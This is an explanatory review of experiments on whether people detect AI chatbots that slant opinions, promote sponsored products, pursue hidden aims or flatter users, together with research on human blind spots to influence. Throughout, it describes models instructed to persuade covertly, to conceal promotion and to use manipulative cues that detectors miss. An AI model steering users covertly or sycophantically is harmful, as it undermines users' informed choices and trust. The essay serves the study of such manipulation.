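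The earlier warning failed, but how far that result applies to other warnings depends on how it was worded, and press accounts differ on this. Dolan writes that the warning explicitly told people about the tool's bias, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. With a notice that general, people would know to be careful but not what to discount. The search alerts, by contrast, concerned a list of results that people could keep exploring. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work better beside each biased suggestion.

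Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. This also gives him his own version to compare with the AI's suggestions. It seems a sensible habit, though neither experiment tested it.

### Chatbots that take a side

People can question a chatbot and object to its answers, which might help them notice a slant. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which a Republican turned against multifamily zoning, tested this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each person discussed one obscure topic that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. Besides zoning, the topics were the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts trade in wildlife; covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage; and a foreign policy of acting without allies.

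Most participants used the chatbot like a search engine but still got slanted answers. In about 81 percent of opening messages, they asked what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

Belonging to the opposite party gave people little protection. On the conservative topics, Democrats became more supportive with the conservative chatbot than with the neutral one, and Republicans became less supportive with the liberal one. The conservative chatbot moved Republicans no further than the neutral one did, probably because most of them already agreed with it. On the liberal topics, even the neutral chatbot raised support in both parties. The liberal chatbot raised it no further, and only the conservative one had a different effect.

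This may be partly because the topics were obscure. Fisher and colleagues chose them so that few people would have firm opinions, and a Democrat who has never heard of covenant marriage may not know that conservatives tend to favour it. It would probably be harder to change people's views on abortion or gun control.

The budget task used more familiar subjects. Participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services, then showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. Nearly half of them asked the chatbot what it thought. These are the average changes when the chatbot opposed the participant's party, in percentage points of the budget:

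| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Every change went in the direction of the chatbot's slant, but not all of them differed significantly from the changes among people who had used the neutral chatbot. The difference was significant for education in both parties, for veterans' services among Democrats, and for public safety among Republicans.

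Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54 percent called it biased, with the same share in both parties. They shifted their opinions and budgets about as much as those who hadn't noticed. Because of the hostile media effect, one would expect those who noticed to shift less even if noticing itself did nothing, since they should include many people who already disagreed with the slant and were inclined to resist it.

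This is some evidence that noticing the bias does not strongly protect people, but the test could easily have missed a weak effect. Only 51 Democrats and 50 Republicans recognised the bias, or about 25 from each party for each slanted chatbot. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers may be too small. Some participants may also have recognised the bias only after submitting their answers, when the researchers asked about it.

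The experiment offers only weak evidence that knowing about AI helps people resist an assistant's slant. Fisher and colleagues asked participants whether they knew more about AI than most people, and 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans said they did. Among Democrats discussing conservative topics, those who claimed more knowledge were significantly less affected by the slant. Two differences in the budget task were in the same direction but were not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08 and 0.09).

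Fisher and colleagues looked for such a difference in each party on two kinds of topic and four services, which made 12 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.10 among them, and they found three. Democrats who claimed to know more about AI were also younger, and Republicans who did were better educated and more often men, so age or schooling might account for the result. The paper recommends educating people about AI as a defence against bias, but it also describes these findings, more fairly, as a source of hypotheses and not as conclusive.

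### Warnings that name the other party

Fisher and colleagues couldn't control who noticed the slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, addressed this by randomly assigning people reasons to be suspicious. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT about one such belief. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade the person of the economists' view, using whatever arguments and tone would be most effective while staying truthful.

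A quarter of participants saw no message before the conversation. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. In the third group, Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from data with a liberal skew, and Democrats read that the skew was conservative. The last group read the same message as the third, along with facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

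Among people who had seen no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general notice made no detectable difference. Agreement fell by 0.93 points among people who saw the message about the other party's influence, and by 0.86 points when the facts about Altman were added. The 0.86-point fall represents 28 percent less persuasion than with no message, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 40 percent. Without a message, 34.4 percent of people gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the strongest message.

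The strongest message seems to have made people argue more. They wrote longer replies, pushed back more often, and showed little sign of having stopped paying attention. Afterwards, they were also slightly less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions.

In this experiment, however, resistance meant that people kept more of their mistaken beliefs. Republicans and Democrats received messages that described the same chatbot in opposite ways, and both groups became more resistant to it. Neither group learned anything about whether a particular argument was sound. The messages therefore made people more ready to distrust the chatbot, but nothing in the results suggests that they became better at recognising slant. Some distrust was reasonable, since ChatGPT's arguments were selected to persuade them.

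These messages mentioned only a slant towards the opposing party. DiGiuseppe and Robison told nobody that ChatGPT favoured that person's own side, so their results don't show that a warning works whenever it names the direction of the slant. A Democrat who learns that a chatbot leans liberal might become more careful or might decide that it has good judgement. That warning should be tested separately, because without help people are least likely to notice a slant towards their own side.

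### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

In all of these chatbot and autocomplete experiments, researchers had told the AI which side to take. Ordinary assistants have no such instructions, but they may still lean to one side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examined how six of them affect opinion: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation. Three quarters discussed the proposals with a model, and the rest talked to one about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave.

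To judge whether the models' influence was good or bad, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had already run deliberative polls on all 65 proposals.

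People who discussed the political proposals with a model changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points, and those who discussed the chatbot proposals changed theirs by 1.30. These averages ignore direction, so they include the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice. The conversations had a modest effect compared with models instructed to persuade. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The researchers found no such relationship among people who had only discussed travel.

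This is a reason not to assume that every change of opinion after talking to an AI is a sign of manipulation, but it doesn't show that the models are neutral. The organisers of a deliberative poll have to decide what counts as balanced briefing material, and a model could move people in the same direction as a poll does for worse reasons. Hewitt and colleagues also left out immigration and other issues where the relevant facts had changed since the polls, and half of their 12 topics were about chatbots.

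The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but conversations with a model did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, because a model is more likely than a fellow citizen from the other party to tell people what they want to hear. They didn't test this explanation.

Participants' impressions of a model were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, but the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the six models affected opinion. The researchers also cite earlier work in which different models had strongly correlated political biases. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first for slant may therefore get an answer that leaves out the same arguments.

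## Noticing hidden promotion and manipulation in conversation

People miss advertising even on ordinary web pages, though it should be easier to notice than political slant because someone has paid for it and the rules often require a label. Native advertising is paid material that looks like the articles around it. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people a news story of this kind, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. More people recognised it when the label said "advertising" or "sponsored", and when the label appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the story instead of at the top. Those who recognised the advertising generally thought less of it.

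The persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994, explains why recognition should matter. In their account, people learn over a lifetime how salespeople and advertisers work. When a customer trying on a coat recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, it means something different to her, and she can decide how to respond. She may walk away, haggle, or buy the coat anyway because she likes it. Under the model, people have to recognise a tactic before they can use what they know about selling, but it doesn't predict that they will always resist a tactic they recognise.

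Chatbots make promotion harder to recognize. On a search page, people can scroll past sponsored results or block them with software. Salvi and colleagues point out that in a conversation, the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them.

### A shop with sponsored books

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people noticed that a chatbot was secretly promoting books. The experiment compared five versions of the same shop. The 2,012 participants, Americans who regularly read e-books, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so the sponsored ones were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would have picked one about 20 percent of the time.

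One group used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the mildest version, it showed only the catalogue's descriptions. In the second, it had hidden instructions to push the sponsored books strongly and never mention the sponsorship. The third version pushed them just as strongly, but participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted product had a "Sponsored" label. In the fourth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

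Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Correct among the books they named | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
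| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. Telling the chatbot to persuade them raised the share of sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points, with no significant differences between the five models. Even if everyone who noticed the bias chose a sponsored book, at least 38.9 percent of the people using the chatbot told to persuade them must have chosen one without noticing.

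It is less clear whether this harmed them. After choosing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Of those who used the persuading chatbot, 37.6 percent kept the book, compared with 33.1 percent of those who used the search page, but the difference was not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had produced real conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, so they can't have cared much about their book. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so the chatbot usually steered people towards books about as good as the alternatives. A chatbot promoting a company's inferior product would be a harder test.

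The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 points among people who had used the persuading chatbot and by an insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. Most people still wanted the book they had kept, but some evidently minded how the chatbot had promoted it.

### The failure to notice

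To score well on detection, a participant had to notice some bias and then name the right books. For the chatbot that persuaded people without telling them, the two steps combine as follows:

0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

The score would have risen from 17.9 to only 22.3 percent if everyone who noticed the promotion had named only sponsored books, but to 80.1 percent if everyone had noticed it and then named books as accurately as this minority did. The score was therefore low mainly because most people didn't notice the promotion. But those who noticed may have been unusually attentive, so the rest might have named the wrong books even if someone had told them to look.

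The score is also lenient about naming, because only wrong answers lower it. Someone who saw three promoted books and correctly named only one gets full marks.

A more serious problem is that every version of the shop promoted something. "No bias" was therefore never the right answer, and the experiment has no false-alarm rate to compare with the 22.3 percent.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions provides the best substitute for a false-alarm rate. It put sponsored books first, so the 10.7 percent of its users who reported bias were in a sense right. But only 37.6 percent of the books they named were sponsored, compared with about 20 percent expected from guessing, so many of these users were probably just suspicious. If we treat 10.7 percent as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 and the criterion about 1.0 for the persuading chatbot, while d′ is only about 0.2 for the chatbot that hid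 its persuasion.

These rough figures suggest that people were slightly better than chance at telling a persuading chatbot from a neutral one, and were very reluctant to call either biased. With the same ability but without that reluctance, they would call about 60 percent of persuading chatbots biased, but also about 40 percent of neutral ones.

Some of the reluctance may come from the word "bias" in the question. A participant might have noticed that the chatbot strongly favored one novel and assumed the novel deserved it.

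### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

Salvi and colleagues drew up a list of 11 persuasion techniques from a sample of conversations, then had three language models look for them in all 1,207 conversations with the persuading versions of the chatbot. The figures here are for the version with neither labels nor instructions to hide.

The chatbot nearly always praised sponsored books more strongly than their catalogue descriptions warranted, but seldom did so for other books. It was also much more likely to say that a sponsored book suited the reader's tastes. It rarely made plainly false claims, such as inventing an award, so checking its claims against the catalogue would have exposed little.

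The best predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats that dampened interest in the other books and flat descriptions of them that read more like genre labels. These are associations, because the model chose its techniques as the conversation went along and may have used different ones with readers who were easy to persuade. But they suggest why so few people noticed. A customer who reads a warm paragraph about one novel and a dull line about another will naturally conclude that the first is better, since a good bookseller might describe them the same way. To suspect the chatbot, the customer would have to know that the second novel deserved a better description.

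Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others, which a careful user could have noticed. The chatbot that hid its persuasion was told to keep the descriptions similar in length, and its gap was 29 words. It also claimed personal fit less often and described the other books more fully. Hiding removed much of the chatbot's influence, reducing sponsored choices by 20.5 points, while the share of people who noticed bias fell by only 7.7 points. A company that expected no penalty for obvious promotion would therefore sell more by not hiding it.

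### What the labels changed

The warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22.3 to 39.9 percent, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so labels may reduce sponsored choices by somewhat more than 5.7 points. Even with the largest reduction in that range, 46 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book, far more than with the neutral chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

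Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label that the product was sponsored, but not that the chatbot's description was a sales pitch. The debriefing supports this. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels abandoned their books about as often as people who hadn't, so even those who had seen them seem to have learned something new from the explanation. In some labelled conversations, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

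Another, less worrying explanation is that readers may have seen the label, assumed some exaggeration, and still liked the sound of the book. Friestad and Wright's model allows for this, and it would be a sensible way to choose a free book. The experiment can't show how many people reasoned this way and how many ignored the label.

### What people chose after noticing

If recognition protects people, those who notice that a chatbot is steering them should follow it less. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, compared people who noticed with people who didn't. They gave 528 British participants ten minutes to ask a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels with similar ratings and prices, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then asked which they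 would buy. The assistant had hidden instructions to favour one novel for some participants and the other for the rest, and not to lie.

In one conversation, the assistant promoted *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story, to a participant who liked fantasy and crime novels. It admitted that *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish fall from the sky, was closer to fantasy. Then it asked whether it wasn't exciting to try a book outside one's usual genres. The participant agreed, and the assistant recommended *Norwegian Wood* to suit their "adventurous spirit". When promoting *Kafka on the Shore* to someone who liked thrillers, the assistant said the novel was like a puzzle.

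Each of these reasons sounds as if the assistant chose it to suit the reader's taste. To recognise it as a sales technique, the reader would need to know what the assistant would have said if it had been selling the other book.

After participants had chosen a book, Werner and colleagues asked them whether the assistant had tried to influence them and in which direction, and offered £2 for getting both answers right. About 61 percent said that it had, and 96.3 percent of those named the right book. This experiment also lacks a neutral assistant, but the question about direction partly makes up for that. Participants who were merely suspicious would have had to guess the direction, and about half of them would have guessed wrong. Only 3.7 percent of those who said yes got it wrong, so probably no more than about 7 percent of them were guessing, which means that most participants did detect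 the steering, despite the paper's title.

These participants had more help than the book buyers in the American experiment. The instructions told them that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. They had only two books to compare, were asked about influence instead of bias, and earned money for a correct answer. Someone using a shopping assistant at home has none of this help, so 61 percent is probably near the upper end of what to expect.

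The steering still had a statistically significant effect on participants who noticed it. The effect seemed stronger among those who hadn't noticed, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Overall, about 36 percent of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had promoted it. There was no neutral assistant, so this figure compares steering toward one book with steering toward the other. If the assistant promoted both books equally well, it moved choices by about 18 percentage points in each direction.

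This result is weaker evidence against the value of noticing than it first appears. Some people may have noticed only when the researchers asked, after they had chosen. The purchase was also imaginary, and the researchers chose the two novels for their similarity. Someone who knows that the assistant is promoting *Norwegian Wood* still doesn't know whether *Kafka on the Shore* is better, and what the assistant said may well be true. Discounting the advice completely would mean ignoring the only information they had.

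### Advertisements in everyday answers

Shoppers at least know that someone may want to sell them something. In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) describe how people responded when ads appeared in answers to other kinds of questions. The chatbot they built for the experiment in *Ads that Talk Back* profiled the user from the conversation, found a matching product, and mentioned it where it was relevant. For instance, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-counting app.

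The 179 participants didn't know the study was about advertising. They used a chatbot without advertisements, one with hidden advertisements, or one that labelled its sponsored suggestions. Half of those with labelled advertisements said they hadn't noticed any advertising language. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 60 people, so the true share could easily be 40 or 60 percent. But the label probably didn't protect people who didn't notice any advertising.

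The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, but many participants preferred the answers that contained them, and some found these answers friendlier and more helpful. People who rely on a drop in quality to alert them to advertising may therefore miss it. Several participants said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot, which would leave them with little reason to examine its suggestions.

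Tang and Shin advise users to look for faint disclosure text, to ask whether an obscure brand really belongs in the answer, and to watch for sudden changes of tone. Looking for disclosure text is sound advice wherever companies follow the disclosure rules. The other two checks will catch clumsy advertising, but famous brands can also pay for mentions, and a model that writes the whole answer can keep the same tone in the sponsored part.

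Most commercial chatbots don't yet work like this one. OpenAI has started to show advertisements in ChatGPT but, according to Tang and Shin, says the advertisements won't change the chatbot's replies. As long as that holds, the users' task is closer to the ordinary one of recognising an advertisement beside the text.

### Advisers with hidden aims

A chatbot might have a hidden aim unrelated to a product, such as keeping a user talking or getting them to reveal personal information. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots with hidden objectives on financial and emotional decisions. Some of the chatbots also used established psychological strategies, but those with only a hidden objective were nearly as effective. Someone who has learned to recognise the strategies would have fewer signs to notice in a chatbot that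 doesn't use them.

The participants were more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people may trust AI too much on questions involving numbers because they consider it objective. People may also know their own feelings better than they know investments, which would give them something to check the advice against.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of personal questions. Their 1,035 British and American participants each picked a question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o over five to ten rounds of messages. In some conversations, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging a lonely person to depend on it or urging someone to spend more. In others, the hidden incentive was meant to benefit the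 user, such as encouraging them to rely less on AI. The rest had no hidden incentive. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to apply existing manipulation-detection methods to the transcripts, to test whether conversations that contained more manipulation also changed people's beliefs more. One method checked for any unethical persuasive strategy, and its results were almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs moved (about −0.02). A rating of how persuasive the model had been did slightly better, at 0.14. When the researchers asked language models to predict the change in belief directly, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5, but the models consistently underestimated the size of the change.

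The researchers' measure of belief change probably weakened the first two relationships, because it counted the size of each change but not its direction. A person who reacted against a crude guilt trip by moving 20 points away from the chatbot's aim counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. A method could therefore be quite good at finding manipulation and still do badly on this test. Even so, the result shows that manipulative language in a transcript is a poor guide to how much the conversation changed someone's mind.

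### Manipulative wording and its success

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues allow a better comparison because they record whether people moved toward the model's assigned goal. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to Gemini 3 Pro, and then divided it again. The model had a covert goal, such as moving more money into the risky fund. For one group, it also had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that argued for the same side, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

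People's choices afterwards seemed to have real consequences. In the finance studies, they could stake part of a bonus on their chosen mix of funds. In the health studies, which compared two invented food supplements, they could give up some of the bonus for a trial of one. The table gives the main results for the three countries together:

| Subject | Conversation compared with cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
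|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changed more beliefs and led more people to stake money | Strengthened more existing beliefs, but reversed no more of them |
| Health | With only a covert goal, strengthened fewer existing preferences | Reversed more preferences |

The instructions to manipulate therefore helped the model in some comparisons but not in others. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, because they had tested their counting software only on that subject. In those conversations, the instructions more than tripled the model's use of cues but did not significantly increase its influence.

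The individual cues had mixed results too. People were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's favour when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it spoke ill of other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly related to what people did afterwards. Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off, perhaps because they are familiar enough to recognise. But the resistance may also have come first and led the model to use these appeals.

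The weak results in health have more than one explanation. Participants rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other two subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick rigidly to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other people. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so even a consistent finding from Western participants might not hold elsewhere.

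For someone trying to detect manipulation, the most important figure may be how seldom the model with only a covert goal used any of the eight cues. They appeared in 8.8 percent of its replies. If they were spread evenly, a conversation with five replies would contain none of them with a probability of

(1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 0.63

A user who recognised every cue on the list would still have found nothing suspicious in nearly two thirds of such conversations, although the model was pursuing a hidden goal in all of them. The cues probably clustered in certain conversations, which would leave even more conversations with none.

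## Noticing that one's own view has moved

Someone who finds nothing suspicious in a chatbot's replies can still check for an effect by asking whether their opinion has changed and why. To answer, they must remember their earlier opinion and know what changed it. Psychologists were studying both abilities long before chatbots existed, and found that people often misremember their earlier opinions and misjudge what changed them, without realising it.

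### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. A person may be unaware of what influenced them, unaware that they responded at all, or aware of both without connecting them. On this account, people who explain a choice give whatever reason seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

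In one experiment, researchers asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent picked the pair on the far right, and only 12 percent picked the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had made a difference, almost everyone said it had not.

They can't all have been right, but many of them may have been. If position had no effect, about 25 in every 100 people would still have picked the far-right pair. Position accounts for the other 15, but we can't tell from the data who they were. Research on AI has the same problem. In one of the autocomplete experiments, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Everyone may have moved a little, or half the users may have moved a full point and the rest not at all. So when most users of such an assistant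 deny that it influenced them, some may be right.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't observe. When they reanalysed one of the experiments, they found evidence that participants did know what had affected them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also defended people's reports as useful data, especially when people think aloud during a task instead of explaining themselves later. Most surveys about AI influence ask people to explain themselves afterwards.

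### Remembering an earlier opinion

People might notice that their opinion has changed even if they don't know the cause. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in 1970 with students who had said how much control students should have over the courses a university offers. A week later, the students wrote essays against their own side. Those who had been free to refuse moved towards the position in their essay. When the researchers asked similar students to recall their answers from the week before, the students recalled opinions close to the new position. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites the result as a sign of how short-lived such opinions can be.

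PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* (2007) describes another experiment, which makes it less likely that the students had simply forgotten their earlier answers. People whose opinions changed during a group discussion misremembered what they had thought beforehand, sometimes dramatically, while a control group recalled its earlier opinions correctly. PsyBlog attributes this to people checking their current opinion and assuming they had always held it. The effect may have been unusually strong because they didn't know the researchers wanted to change their minds, and someone who had campaigned for one side would presumably remember their earlier view.

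People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy are more like the participants in these experiments than like campaigners. If they later think the chatbot only confirmed what they already believed, their impression isn't good evidence that it did.

### Defending answers one never gave

People can miss a complete reversal of an opinion they stated moments ago. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey, some of them general principles and others about disputes in the news. The researchers then used a magic trick to replace two of the statements with their opposites, left the ratings unchanged, and asked participants to explain their ratings. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

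Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) surveyed voters during a Swedish general election campaign and altered their answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each voter seemed to support the other side. Voters noticed at most 22 percent of the changes. After explaining the altered answers and seeing an overall score, nearly half were willing to consider switching coalitions.

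Considering a switch falls well short of voting for the other side, and the result may not hold elsewhere. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the method in Argentina, in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and voting intentions didn't change. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't reported an alteration. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection". Another possible explanation is that people mostly overlook changes to opinions they never held firmly, and are less confident about those anyway.

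*Depolarizing American voters* reports that giving Americans false feedback about their survey answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

Researchers call this failure choice blindness. It isn't quite persuasion, because only the participants themselves argued for the new position in these experiments. Some may also have noticed something odd and been too polite to mention it. Still, the results show that people don't reliably compare an opinion in front of them with the one they gave earlier. A chatbot user would have to make that comparison whenever the chatbot restated their view in slightly different words.

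### Who seems easy to influence

People could compensate for all this by assuming that they are as easy to influence as anyone else, but they tend to assume that they are harder to influence. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. They described several common biases to participants, who rated themselves as less prone to these biases than the average American. In another experiment, participants who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about people's tendency to rate themselves that way.

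In 1983, W. Phillips Davison described a similar belief about the media and called it the third-person effect. In a few small, informal surveys, he found that people expected campaign messages and other publicity to affect others more than themselves. His opening example is from the Second World War, when Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging black American soldiers not to risk their lives for white men. Their white officers withdrew the unit the next day, although Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

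Someone who claims to be harder to influence than average may be right, but too many people make this claim for all of them to be right. General advice about manipulation may therefore do little, since people can agree with all of it and think it applies to somebody else.

In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues published three experiments on overcoming this belief. They taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured a genuine authority from those that featured a false one, such as a model posing as a stockbroker. In the first experiment, students who took the lesson found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. General distrust would have made both less persuasive, so the lesson seems to have helped students tell them apart. In the second, the lesson also worked on new advertisements, later and outside the laboratory.

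In the third experiment, some students judged a deceptive advertisement, then learned that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. These students resisted deceptive advertisements most. Merely telling students they were vulnerable worked less well.

This is encouraging, but the lesson gave students a fairly simple question to ask, which was whether the person in the picture was a real expert on the product. No equally simple question reveals what a chatbot has left out. Like the lesson, a chatbot could still show users that they had been misled, by placing a slanted answer they had just accepted beside the arguments it omitted.

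### Judging one's own work with AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that people who worked with a biased AI were similarly unaware of how much it influenced them. In one of their experiments, which had 1,401 participants in total, people estimated what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right and then saw an AI's estimate. One version of the AI was accurate, and another consistently estimated too high. The biased version increased the bias in people's later estimates about as much as the accurate version improved their accuracy, but participants reported that the biased version had influenced them less.

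Participants may have seen that the AI's estimates were poor and assumed they had ignored them. Or they may have known that the AI swayed them and not wanted to admit it, since following a bad adviser is more embarrassing than following a good one. This second explanation is possible in any survey that asks people whether an AI influenced them. Paying people for correct answers, as Werner and colleagues did when they asked about steering, wouldn't easily solve this, because researchers don't know what any particular person would have thought without the AI and so can't be sure which answers are correct.

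A test score is easier to check. Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same problems without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The researchers replicated this with 452 more people. (Confidence also rose in Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender" experiments.)

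People with more AI literacy judged their scores less accurately. This gives some reason to doubt that knowing about AI will make users more careful, but it is only a correlation. The researchers measured AI literacy by asking people to rate their own knowledge, so the questionnaire may partly have identified people who rate themselves highly at everything.

Using AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test. People who had practised without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the experiment's five groups were not significant. People also tended to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the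 right one would have the higher confidence rating about 75 percent of the time without AI and 70 percent with it, compared with 50 percent by chance. This difference between the groups was not significant either. People may be more modest about what they have learned than about work that AI helped them produce, but a difference in difficulty between the two tests could also explain the different results.

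### Mistaking agreement for objectivity

A sycophantic chatbot leaves users on the same side of an issue, but it may make their views stronger or more certain. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and health care.

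*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These are small changes from a single short conversation. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the results apply more clearly to a chatbot instructed to agree than to ordinary GPT-4o.

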